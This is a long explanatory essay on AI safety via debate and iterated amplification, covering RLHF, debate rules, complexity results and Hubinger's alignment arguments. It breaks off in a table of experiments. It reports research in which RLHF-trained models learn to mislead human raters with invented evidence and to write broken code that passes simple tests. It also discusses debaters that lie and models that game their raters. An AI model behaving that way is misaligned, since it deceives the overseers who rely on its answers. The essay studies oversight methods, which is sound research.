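# AI safety via debate as a training task, and its relation to amplification

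## Human approval as a training signal, and the idea of amplification

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two copies of a system argue before a human judge, and the copy the judge prefers gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while they worked at OpenAI. Amplification, a related proposal from the same year and partly from the same people, has a person answer hard questions with the help of copies of a model, then trains the model on the answers. Both proposals address the worry that human approval becomes a bad guide once an AI system's work gets too hard for humans to judge.

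### How approval becomes a score

Most of what people want from a language model can't be scored automatically. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so developers use people's judgments instead. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method that collects these judgments while the model trains. The model produces behaviour, and people compare samples of it in pairs and pick the one they prefer. Meanwhile, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. Its predictions are used to train the first model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training algorithm makes the ones that score well more likely.

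The reward model is usually trained on the assumption that if two answers' scores differ by d, a person will prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when they differ by one point. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The trained model can then rate far more outputs than any group of people could read.

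This method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), therefore trains on a signal two steps removed from what developers care about. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward, for a factual question, is whether the answer is correct. The human reward is the rating that a person with limited time gives. The proxy reward, the only one the language model is trained to increase, is the reward model's prediction of that rating.

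### A report that nobody has time to check

Suppose a company trains a model to write long research reports, and asks a rater which of two reports on the same question is better. To answer, the rater would have to know which claims are true. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that one claim can take hours to verify and that a report may contain hundreds. At one hour each, checking two hundred claims would take five weeks of full-time work, which is more time than any rater is given.

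Even specialists can be unreliable judges of model-written reports. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists, had models write reports on research questions the specialists had proposed, and let each specialist choose the three reports they felt most confident about. Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid some whose status they already knew. The specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%, if the task was only to judge whether each claim was supported.

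Raters who can't check an answer's claims must base their preference on something else. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing AI systems that search the web. Voters tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. In a smaller sample of 800 conversations, approval was correlated with citations that supported the claim (a coefficient of 0.285), but almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (0.273). These are correlations, and other groups of readers seem more careful. *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, found a clear preference for citations that are relevant to the claim. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. They preferred fewer citations overall, but length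 still had a large effect on their choices. A reader can spot a mismatch with the reference list in a minute, though, which is much less time than it takes to check whether the cited paper supports the sentence.

These weaknesses matter mainly because a model that gains reward by exploiting them during training will do so more often. Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, and human readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After the model was trained on a reward model built from ordinary chatbot ratings, readers approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were correct barely more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate at which readers accepted the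 wrong answer rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. On programming problems, it learned to write partly broken code that passed the simple tests people tend to run.

The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the readers had only three minutes for a 5,000-token passage. With an afternoon, they would surely have caught more errors. But a rater who has an afternoon to check the two hundred claims in the research report is about as short of time as those readers were. Worse, the company would see only that approval had gone up.

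### Giving the judge some help

One response is to let humans keep scoring but help them judge better. Huang and colleagues found some evidence that this can work. In their study, AI agents disputed the current label on a claim and submitted evidence, and the specialists only had to decide who had the better case. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose over four rounds to 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from going over the same material repeatedly, but it is still a large improvement, since the specialists had struggled with those claims on their own.

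Debate and amplification both build this kind of help into training, debate by using an opponent and amplification by breaking the work into pieces. If H is a person and M is a model that answers questions, Amp(M) is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. It's easiest to think of Amp(M) as a single question-answering system with a human at the top.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the example of a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. H cannot work through everything that bears on the choice. So H puts smaller questions to separate copies of M:

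- Which design would be more useful to riders?
- Which one costs less in total?
- What could go wrong with each?

Suppose the copies reply that the first design serves more people, that the second is a fifth cheaper, and that the first needs a tunnel under a river. H then has to judge whether the extra riders are worth the money and the risk of the tunnel, and answers that the city should build the first. H couldn't have looked up that judgment, because it depends on what the city values. Christiano and colleagues want M to learn such value judgments along with the facts by training on answers that contain both.

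A subquestion can be split again. For example, comparing costs can be split into finding similar projects, seeing what they cost, and working out how this one differs. *Iterated Amplification and Debate*, a set of slides from the Future of Life Institute, gives a longer example. It starts with managing the security of a large computer network, moves to defending particular servers, and ends with deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, which a person can do. H can also handle a long document by looking at only small parts of it and handing the rest to copies of M.

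So far M has only assisted H. In the training step, M learns to produce the final answer directly from the question, without H or the subquestions. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies. This model then generates the training data in H's place.

### What happens when the process repeats

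At the start M gives random answers, so its help is useless and Amp(M) is no better than H alone. M first learns to copy the answers H can give unaided. With M's help, H can then answer questions that split into ones M has learned to answer. M learns those answers too, which makes it a better assistant. Amp(M) stays a little better than M as M is repeatedly trained to match it.

If training goes in separate rounds, M copies perfectly, and H always asks three subquestions, then after the first round M behaves like one person. After the second it behaves like a team of four, one person who consulted three others, and after the third like a team of thirteen. After ten rounds M is imitating a team of 29,524 people, each of whom did only a small piece of the work. Real training is messier and M copies imperfectly, but this growth is why Christiano and colleagues speak of approximating an exponentially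 large team of copies of H.

With unlimited time, data and model capacity, M would eventually stop changing because it would already answer every question as Amp(M) does. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes this end point as a massive tree of humans consulting each other. Christiano calls it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a human answers questions by consulting other humans, who can do the same, and so on. Nobody can build HCH, but it is the ideal target of the training.

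The experiments in the original paper used much simpler problems than transit systems. In one, M had to predict where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 positions is applied many times. This problem is easy to split, because applying a shuffle 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times again. A short program played the part of H and supplied about 7,000 such steps over the whole of training. M learned this task and four similar ones almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, which M never saw. Errors did build up somewhat with depth, since a hard question is answered correctly only if several easier ones are. The experiments show that the loop can work when somebody knows how to split the problem, but Christiano and colleagues are clear that they don't test whether people can split interesting real problems. The paper does point out that the copies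 only have to help H a little for M to learn something from Amp(M).

### An answer, a rating or a verdict

So far M has learned by copying, which uses one of three kinds of training signal a human can provide. Much of the disagreement about debate and amplification is over which kind to use.

The human can give an answer for the model to copy. Imitative amplification trains the model M to give the answer that Amp(M) would give, and its ideal limit is HCH.

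The human can instead give a rating, which the model is trained to raise. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Few people could control its joints through the motion, but people can tell a good backflip from a bad one. In approval-based amplification, M learns to give answers that Amp(M) rates highly. This rater has help, unlike the rater of the research report, but M is still trained to win a rater's approval.

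The human can instead judge a contest, as in debate. The reward then depends on what an opponent does, so developers use self-play, in which the model competes against copies of itself and faces a stronger opponent whenever it improves. Systems trained this way have done extremely well at Go and chess. Like those games, debate is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains what the other loses.

The natural stopping point for self-play is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move at random with equal probability. A player who favours rock will lose to an opponent who notices, and so has a reason to change. Training is supposed to find the equilibrium, but it doesn't always do so, since two learners can keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors in response to each other. To know where debate training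 should end, we therefore have to work out what two very good debaters would do in front of a human judge. With imitation, the end point is HCH, at least in theory.

### Two ways for training to go wrong

Hubinger judges every proposal in his survey on two separate safety questions. The first, outer alignment, is whether we would like what a model was trying to do if it were trying to score as well as possible on its training objective. The second, inner alignment, is whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. This second question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), whose first author is Hubinger. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained it as the difference between the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the objective that the model learns to follow internally.

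The report-writing model fails on the first count because its objective is to impress raters, and a report full of convincing falsehoods could score perfectly. It could fail on the second count even if the company trained it on a flawless measure of accuracy. If the most cited paper in each field was always right during training, the model might learn to pursue agreement with that paper rather than accuracy. It would then make errors in a field where the most cited paper is wrong.

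Imitation and contests can both go wrong in either way, and developers can combine them. In one of the eleven proposals in Hubinger's survey, M learns to imitate Amp(M) and also gets reward for helping the human do well at some other task. This second goal is called an auxiliary objective, and developers can gradually reduce its weight (called annealing) until only imitation remains. The auxiliary objective helps only if practice at the second task brings M closer to the amplified human. Hubinger thought this probably requires success at the task to be "highly correlated with good HCH imitation", and he suggested debate as one possible candidate.

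It is unclear whether debate is a good task for training a model that is meant to behave like an amplified human. A debater is rewarded for beating an opponent, while the humans in HCH are not trying to beat anybody. But a good debater can also find the weak point in an argument and explain it to a person who hasn't seen it, a skill the humans in HCH would use constantly.

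## The case for debate

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right may still see a mistake once somebody points it out. But critics can be wrong too, so the person also needs to hear objections to the criticism, and perhaps replies to those objections. Irving and colleagues turn this exchange into a game and train a model to play both sides.

### The rules

In the simplest version, two debaters called Alice and Bob play in front of a human judge:

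1. Alice and Bob both see a question.
2. Each of them states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater simply tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also gets an instruction in plain language, for example to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing.

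Alice and Bob are normally copies of one model, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each copy read the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes. That would make a deliberate lie easy for the opponent to spot, though not always easy to prove to the judge.

Debate allows only one winner, even though the aim is for both debaters to be honest. Nobody has a formula for honesty, and if both debaters could earn a reward by appearing honest, they could back up each other's false statements and both collect it. When only one can win, each debater gains by exposing the other's false statements.

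In the example of the research report with two hundred claims, Bob quotes the claim he thinks is false and says why, Alice defends it, and the rater spends an hour on that claim instead of five weeks on the report. People could judge questions about an enormous image or a large part of the web in the same way, as long as the debaters can't fake the pieces they reveal. Debate doesn't help if the deciding evidence is never shown, such as the coin in a dispute over whether it landed heads.

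### Why lies should lose

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a story consistent with many facts, while the opponent only needs to find one fact that contradicts it.

Irving and colleagues tried this informally with human players. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. They can say whatever they like, and each may reveal a single pixel, which is always genuine. Suppose Alice truthfully says that one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, has to say the spot is something else, such as a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below it. Bob then has to make up an explanation for those pixels too, and eventually he says something that Alice can disprove by revealing her pixel. The honest player tended to win, though the judge usually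 had to ask for information slowly so that the liar had time to think.

In that game, a pixel can settle a dispute. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, raises the worry that lying may be easier where statements are hard to check. It leaves this as a question for experiments, as do Irving and colleagues.

If lying really is harder, they hope that three other things are true:

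- At every equilibrium of the game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details that the other has missed.
- Ordinary training methods can find something close to an equilibrium and stay there, although honest debaters might forget how to catch lies and so make lying pay again.
- The resulting models are about as strong as models trained with no safety measures at all.

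Beth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher who had run debates between human players, gave a different kind of argument on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. She suggested that if people don't lean even slightly towards the truth when two equally able debaters argue against each other, we are in trouble whatever we do. This is a good reason to try debate, but not evidence that people do lean that way.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

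The full case for an answer is usually much too long to read. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge prefers Bob's answer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind and gives up.

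By then the judge has heard very little about either place, and nothing about Bali's beaches or how warm Alaska gets in summer. Those points belong to a tree of possible arguments, in which each statement branches into every reply a debater could make. With ten options at each turn, there are a million possible debates of six statements, and the judge reads only one.

One line of argument can stand for the others because both debaters chose it. If Bob had a stronger objection to Alaska, he would have used it, so if his best objection fails, the judge can infer that his weaker ones would have failed too. Barnes pictures one debater as having the whole tree in mind while the other searches it for a flawed leaf, where a leaf is an end point that a person can check. If the leaf Bob picks is sound, that is evidence for the whole tree, but only if Bob searched well, which is why debate needs skilled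 players.

For the same reason, debaters can't change their minds. If Alice says "Alaska", Bob answers "Bali", and Alice replies "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she loses even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. In training, this rule teaches Alice to open with Hawaii next time, though it would be silly for friends planning a trip. If the judge can correctly compare any two places, two statements are enough to find the best of a thousand destinations, because Alice will lose to a better place unless she opens with the best one.

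In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) describe this reasoning more formally. Once both debaters have given their answers, the argument that follows is a zero-sum game. Its value is the result each side can expect if both play as well as possible. Debaters who know these values can work backwards and choose the answer that will do best in the argument. This is the most persuasive answer, but it is the true one only if the argument favours the truth.

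Another difference from ordinary debating is that Bob can win by refuting just one of Alice's points. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered, but if Bob had to answer everything, the debate would again have to cover the full tree. The one-refutation rule is harder to apply when Alice's case combines many pieces of weak evidence, since no single piece has to be decisive. Irving and colleagues suggest that she state her confidence in each piece, so that Bob can attack only the ones she has overstated. They admit that judges may find this unnatural. A judge who has seen Bob refute one of Alice's points may still be persuaded by another that he never mentioned.

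### What a limited judge could supervise

Irving and colleagues make the argument more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need to solve different problems. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, so for a question n symbols long, H takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ has 31 digits. They consider what a model with unlimited computing power could learn if H were its only supervisor.

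If the model copies H's answers, it learns to answer questions in P, the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. It can't do more than H could do alone.

The model can learn to answer harder questions if it proposes an answer and H checks it. This reaches NP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One such question is whether a van can visit 200 addresses in under 500 kilometres. Finding such a route may take extremely long, but anybody can check a proposed one by adding up the distances. Irving and colleagues compare this to training on human ratings, as with the robot's backflip.

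Now consider whether the shortest route crosses a certain bridge. A route over the bridge doesn't prove this, because a shorter one might exist elsewhere. In a debate, Alice shows her best route over the bridge, Bob tries to show a shorter one that avoids it, and H only has to compare two lengths. In symbols, Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H decides question q in her favour.

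Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow as a power of n, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains P and NP, and most computer scientists think it is much larger, though nobody has proved this. For example, if Go has a turn limit, the question of which player can force a win from a given position is in PSPACE. Two debaters who disagree about the answer can play the game out, and a beginner can judge the result by counting the score.

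Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. In theory, amplification can also solve every problem in PSPACE, which is one reason they consider the two proposals closely related.

### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a weak judge can settle such hard questions. The method works the same way with small numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to seven. The true counts add up to six, so at least one of hers is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until only one number remains, which the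 judge can check.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice's claims imply that 15 is prime. The judge checks, finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and gives Bob the win. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, say by claiming five primes below 8, but Bob would then have traced the error to a different false claim. Her best opening was the true count, six, because if she had also given the correct count for each half, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

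The judge only had to do some addition and test one number. Doubling the range adds one more halving, so a debate about all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ takes a hundred halvings. The fastest direct method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) steps.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches how the same trick works for PSPACE in general. A computer with 50 bits of memory can pass through about a million billion states before repeating. Alice claims that such a run ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains halfway through. Bob disputes one half of the run, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 50 halvings they disagree over a single step, which the judge can check. This only works if the process has no randomness. In a noisy simulation, Alice could pick noise that looks plausible at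 every step but adds up to a very improbable outcome, and Bob couldn't point to any one step as the lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the judge has to read very little of a debate. Suppose the judge would need a million elementary operations to work out who won. Alice writes out all of them, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. He needs about 20 bits to identify it, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The judge reads those bits and three more to check the operation.

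All of these results rest on the strong assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error. Human judges make mistakes and tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. Nobody can write out a human judge's reasoning as a million elementary operations, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters can't see how the judge works. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) begins to develop the separate theory needed for debaters with limited computing power. Irving and colleagues themselves call the complexity results "analogies only". Still, the results establish that a weak judge doesn't, in principle, have to limit what a model can learn.

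The prime debate works largely because Alice's subtotals let Bob skip everything except the part where she is lying. In a toy model from Kovařík and Carey, by contrast, debaters can only reveal basic facts, and the judge has patience for N facts from each side. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, either debater can reveal them all, so the truth wins whatever the opponent does. If it depends on more, the judge may end up far from the truth, since a dishonest debater can use up turns on facts that don't matter. A debate of this kind about the primes below 16 might have to go through the numbers one at a time.

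### An experiment with handwritten digits

The one experiment with machine players in the 2018 paper is close to that toy model. It uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge is a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from six random pixels of the pen stroke, or from four in a second version. Both players see the whole image. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels, which they can't fake.

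| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar doesn't commit to a digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The debate columns give the share of images on which the honest player won, averaged over who moved first. The most quoted result is the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the two figures come from different tasks. The judge had to choose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, but only between two when the liar committed to a digit. The liar, however, could try all nine wrong digits on each image and needed only one to work.

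The results without commitment allow a cleaner comparison because the judge still chose among all ten digits, and the liar won whenever the judge chose wrongly. Accuracy rose by 15 points with six pixels and by 11.5 with four, a decent improvement given that a liar had picked half the pixels. Irving and colleagues attribute this to images being more likely to contain pixels that clearly support the truth than pixels that clearly support a lie.

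Committing to a digit in advance helps for much the same reason that Alice isn't allowed to switch to Hawaii. A liar who has said "8" has to make the pixels look like an 8, and can't wait to see which wrong digit fits best.

The order of play also mattered. As in Kovařík and Carey's toy model, the player who moved second had an edge. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when moving second and 51.0% when moving first. With commitment, the gap shrank to about three percentage points.

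Successful lies mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest player couldn't show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. If they're right, small restrictions on the evidence debaters can use may determine which lies succeed.

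The players in this experiment were not trained. They chose their moves by tree search, a procedure that tried out 10,000 possible continuations before each move, and they could look up how the judge would react to any set of pixels. The experiment therefore shows that the truth usually wins when both sides play very well against this particular judge. It did not test whether a model can learn to play that well, but researchers have since begun to train language models to debate by self-play, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

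### Debaters can choose their side

In the MNIST game, one debater had to lie. In the actual proposal, each debater picks its own answer, and both can pick the same one. If Alice and Bob both say Hawaii, they compete to tell the judge more that is true and useful about it. A debater may still choose to lie, but neither is assigned to fool the judge, so developers aren't deliberately training a deceiver.

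Irving and colleagues assign sides in experiments to test whether lying can win. If the honest player beats any liar, a model trained to win should be honest. The researchers also assign sides because many human players would be honest if they could choose.

Assigning sides can distort comparisons between debate and other methods. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system tries to convince the judge. If they make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge gets worse advice than if the system had chosen which answer to defend, and debate looks better by comparison.

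In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore also studied "open" debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would have given by itself and the other has to oppose it. The model's own answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so a consultant free to choose would have misled the judge much less than half the time. Kenton and colleagues left a fully free choice to future work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) came closer to it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where one model proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree, so neither has to defend a position it would reject.

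A debater can also argue that the question is too hard to settle in the time available. The judge should reward this only if the debater can defend it. If Alice says that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, Bob can answer by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska makes up for. Irving and colleagues acknowledge the risk that "nobody can know" becomes the winning answer to everything, which would make debate useless. Developers would notice that, but they might not notice if debaters were too confident on a few hard questions.

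### From debates to a finished model

After training, the model can stop after step 2 of the game and just give its answer. A model that has learned to win debates should open with an answer it can defend, so users don't have to hear the defence. It could still debate against itself when a question is difficult. But dropping the debate relies on the model answering just as honestly without an opponent, which debate can't guarantee. Irving and colleagues describe debate in their announcement as a way to get a training signal for complicated goals, and they leave it to other methods to ensure that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations.

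The time needed would be a serious problem if people had to judge every debate. If training took a million debates and each took ten minutes to judge, one person would need about 83 years of full-time work to judge them all. Irving and colleagues propose training a reward model on the human verdicts, as in RLHF, and letting it judge most of the debates. If people judged one debate in a hundred, the work would take one person about ten months.

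The learned judge can be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Developers can test the judge by giving the same debates to people and comparing verdicts. Barnes and Filan agreed in their interview that developers would have to keep updating it, since a judge trained on clumsy early debates may misjudge more skilful ones later.

Even with a learned judge, debate uses more computation than training a model to answer directly. A debate-trained model may also need to devote some of its capacity to arguing, and might then be weaker than a model of the same size trained without debate. Developers who can get a stronger model without debate may well do so. Irving and colleagues think the loss in strength could be small, since looking for objections to your own answer is a good way to think, and a strong model might do this even without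 being trained to argue. They also point out that the stronger model may get part of its advantage from answers it can't explain, and that such a model could be dangerous to use.

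## The case for imitating an amplified human

Debate trains a model to win, and nobody knows for certain what it takes to convince a human judge. In January 2020 Hubinger argued that developers should look first at imitative amplification, because they know what model perfect training would produce with that method.

### Judging an objective by its best score

Hubinger calls a training objective "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that scores perfectly on it is at least trying to do what we want. If L(M) is the loss of model M and L* is the lowest loss any model can reach, the condition is

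for every M, if L(M) = L*, then M is trying to do what we want.

The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes, such as a tree of people adding up a budget wrongly. The word "every" makes the test strict, since one bad model tied for first place is enough to fail it.

No real model reaches a perfect score, but an objective that is still good at that score is less likely to break as models improve. The concern is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Ratings, for example, may track quality well while models are weak, then stop doing so when stronger models find other ways to raise them. Training on such an objective can still produce a bad model before the score is perfect, such as one that has learned a stand-in for the objective, which is a failure of inner alignment.

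However, the test may be impossible to pass if taken literally. Two models can give identical answers while one of them also breaks into the computer it runs on, and a loss computed only from answers would be the same for both. Hubinger replies by counting everything a model does to the world as part of its output. This fixes the definition, but actual imitation training compares only text.

### Three end points

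The end point of imitative amplification is HCH, the tree of humans consulting humans. Developers can choose these people, train them and tell them how to work. Hubinger hopes this would leave the humans in full control of what the tree does, so that its output isn't shaped by, say, ideas that spread through it only because they are catchy. He accepts that people in the tree could still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, but claims that we can at least reason about the tree's parts and how they fit together.

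Hubinger shows that approval-based amplification does not end with the answer HCH would rate highest. It produces a tree that alternates people with models, and each model has learned to win approval from the part of the tree below it. In the transit example, M recommends a design, and H rates it after asking an earlier version of M what the tunnel would cost. That version had learned to give estimates that H, helped by a still earlier version, would approve. To trust the answer at the top, we would have to understand all of those models, any of which may have learned to game its rater.

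Training on approval is also attractive because people often recognise good ideas that they would never have had. A model trained this way might therefore become more capable than HCH. Hubinger points out that it might also become less capable, by producing ideas that sound good but don't work. For example, a flawed transit plan could look successful for ten years before it fails.

His case against debate is similar. False claims can be easier to defend than true ones, because they offer fewer points of attack or sound better. Even if that is rare, predicting the end point of debate would require predicting how two superhuman players would use arbitrary text to sway a person. The complexity proofs don't help much, since they describe optimal play only when the judge follows a fixed procedure.

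Hubinger's argument is only about what anyone can know in advance, so he doesn't need to show that optimal debaters would lie. He seems to be right on that narrow point, but knowing that HCH consists of humans is not nearly enough to know that it would be safe.

### Rating by distance

Hubinger mentions a way to turn approval back into imitation. H first answers the question with M's help, then reads M's answer and rates how close it is to H's. If H rates accurately, M does best by giving the same answer as H, and the limit is again HCH.

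He doubts that this avoids the problem, because H still reads M's answer before rating it. Suppose H has chosen the first transit design, and M recommends the second with a clever argument about the tunnel. H may decide that a little more thought would have led to the second design anyway, and rate M's answer as close to H's own. An automatic comparison would leave no human for M to persuade, but it must recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. A language model could probably do that, though it may have weaknesses that M could learn to exploit.

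### What if the humans search?

A year before Hubinger's argument, William Saunders had claimed that the two kinds of amplification barely differ in what they can do. Posting as William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, he compared one training step of each. In his imitation step, the amplified system goes through many candidate answers, asks itself how good each one is and keeps the best, and M learns to give that answer. In the approval step, M proposes an answer, and training makes it more likely in proportion to its rating. With unlimited computation and perfect training, both end with the same answer:

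argmax over X of Amp(M)'s rating of X,

which means the answer X that Amp(M) rates highest.

Two other alignment researchers, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, objected that the first procedure is another way of maximising a rating, not imitation. To imitate Amp(M), developers would record the answers it gives and train M on those. If Amp(M) considers only a few candidates, M should do the same. Saunders replied that the people M imitates can do anything they like, including an enormous search for the highest-rated answer. Developers could tell them to search less, but this might make the system much weaker, and someone would have to work out what kind of limited search is safe.

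A larger search is more likely to turn up an answer that fools the rater. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 would trick H into giving it top marks and choosing it. The chance of finding such a candidate is 0.1% if H considers ten, but about 63% if H has copies of M go through 10,000. A tree of humans who search this way has much the same weakness as the approval tree.

Hubinger's answer is to instruct the humans not to do such things. Saunders agrees that imitation is probably safer by default where people can solve a problem without a search, and he would use it as far as it goes. But he suspects that many problems need a search, including finding better ways to split questions than humans use. He adds that developers can restrict the other methods too, for instance by limiting debaters to direct quotations from a text. If he is right, much of the safety comes from the instructions rather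 than from the choice to copy instead of rate. But a person who searches can still throw out any answer that looks strange, while reinforcement learning keeps trying answers for as long as the training runs.

### Safe, but at what level of ability?

Instructions can also make the tree useless. Wei Dai pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if its members are told to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling HCH aligned therefore means little unless we say how capable it is. Hubinger accepted this and said that carefully instructed humans were more likely to produce a tree that is too weak than one that is misaligned. He also thought it more meaningful to ask about the HCH of a particular human than about HCH at a particular level of ability.

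The trade-off is sharpest when each person in the tree sees only a short message. Short messages help prevent a manipulative text that corrupts one person from spreading to the rest. But people who pass each other short messages and follow simple rules can together carry out any computer program, including one that none of them understands. If developers forbid this, the tree may no longer be able to answer the difficult questions they built it for. A tree of sensible people also may not behave sensibly, just as human societies often do things that no single member would have chosen.

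Hubinger thinks the HCH tree is capable enough as long as people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some tasks need an insight that people can't reach by breaking the task into parts, HCH will fail at them, and so will a model that copies it perfectly.

### When the imitator is too weak

The discussion so far assumes a model that copies perfectly, but Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, considers one that can't. Copying is appealing because the copy never does anything its user wouldn't do. Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock them over exactly as a person would.

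If the robot stacks the blocks slowly every time, it never does what the person does, whereas dropping them every time matches the person in 5% of trials. By this measure, and several other natural ones, the best imitation is to drop the blocks every time. But the user wants the robot to succeed slowly, which the person never demonstrated.

Amplification makes this problem hard to avoid, because each round gives M a larger team to copy. At some point Amp(M) will be able to do things that M lacks the capacity to learn. M might then copy the easy parts of Amp(M)'s answers, such as their confident tone, and leave out the reasoning. Hubinger's argument offers little help with this case, since M is nowhere near the optimum. Developers could perhaps have the amplified human teach at a level M can follow and ease off whenever M stops improving, but they would need a way to detect when that happens.

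Christiano's own response is to fall back on maximisation. Developers could infer what the person is trying to achieve and train the robot to achieve it, or they could train the robot to maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behaviour. The second option is very close to the distance rating that Hubinger distrusts, so a weak imitator may lead developers back towards the approval signal they wanted to avoid.

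Cohen and Hutter (2025) also defend imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they examine six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and reject them all, including the argument about deceptive models from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. But their conclusion doesn't address Christiano's problem, because an imitator can be harmless and still useless, like a robot that always drops its blocks.

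### What the 2018 experiments measured

Christiano and colleagues tested the imitation version on the shuffle problem and four other problems, using a short program in place of H. The program could look up the most basic facts directly.

| Task | How the program split it | Times the program was called |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a shuffle many times | Apply it half as many times, twice over | 7,000 |
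| Find a variable's value in a chain of definitions | Look up its definition, then find the values it depends on | 6,000 |
| Find the label shared by a group of linked points | Find a point nearer the labelled one, then ask again from there | 20,000 |
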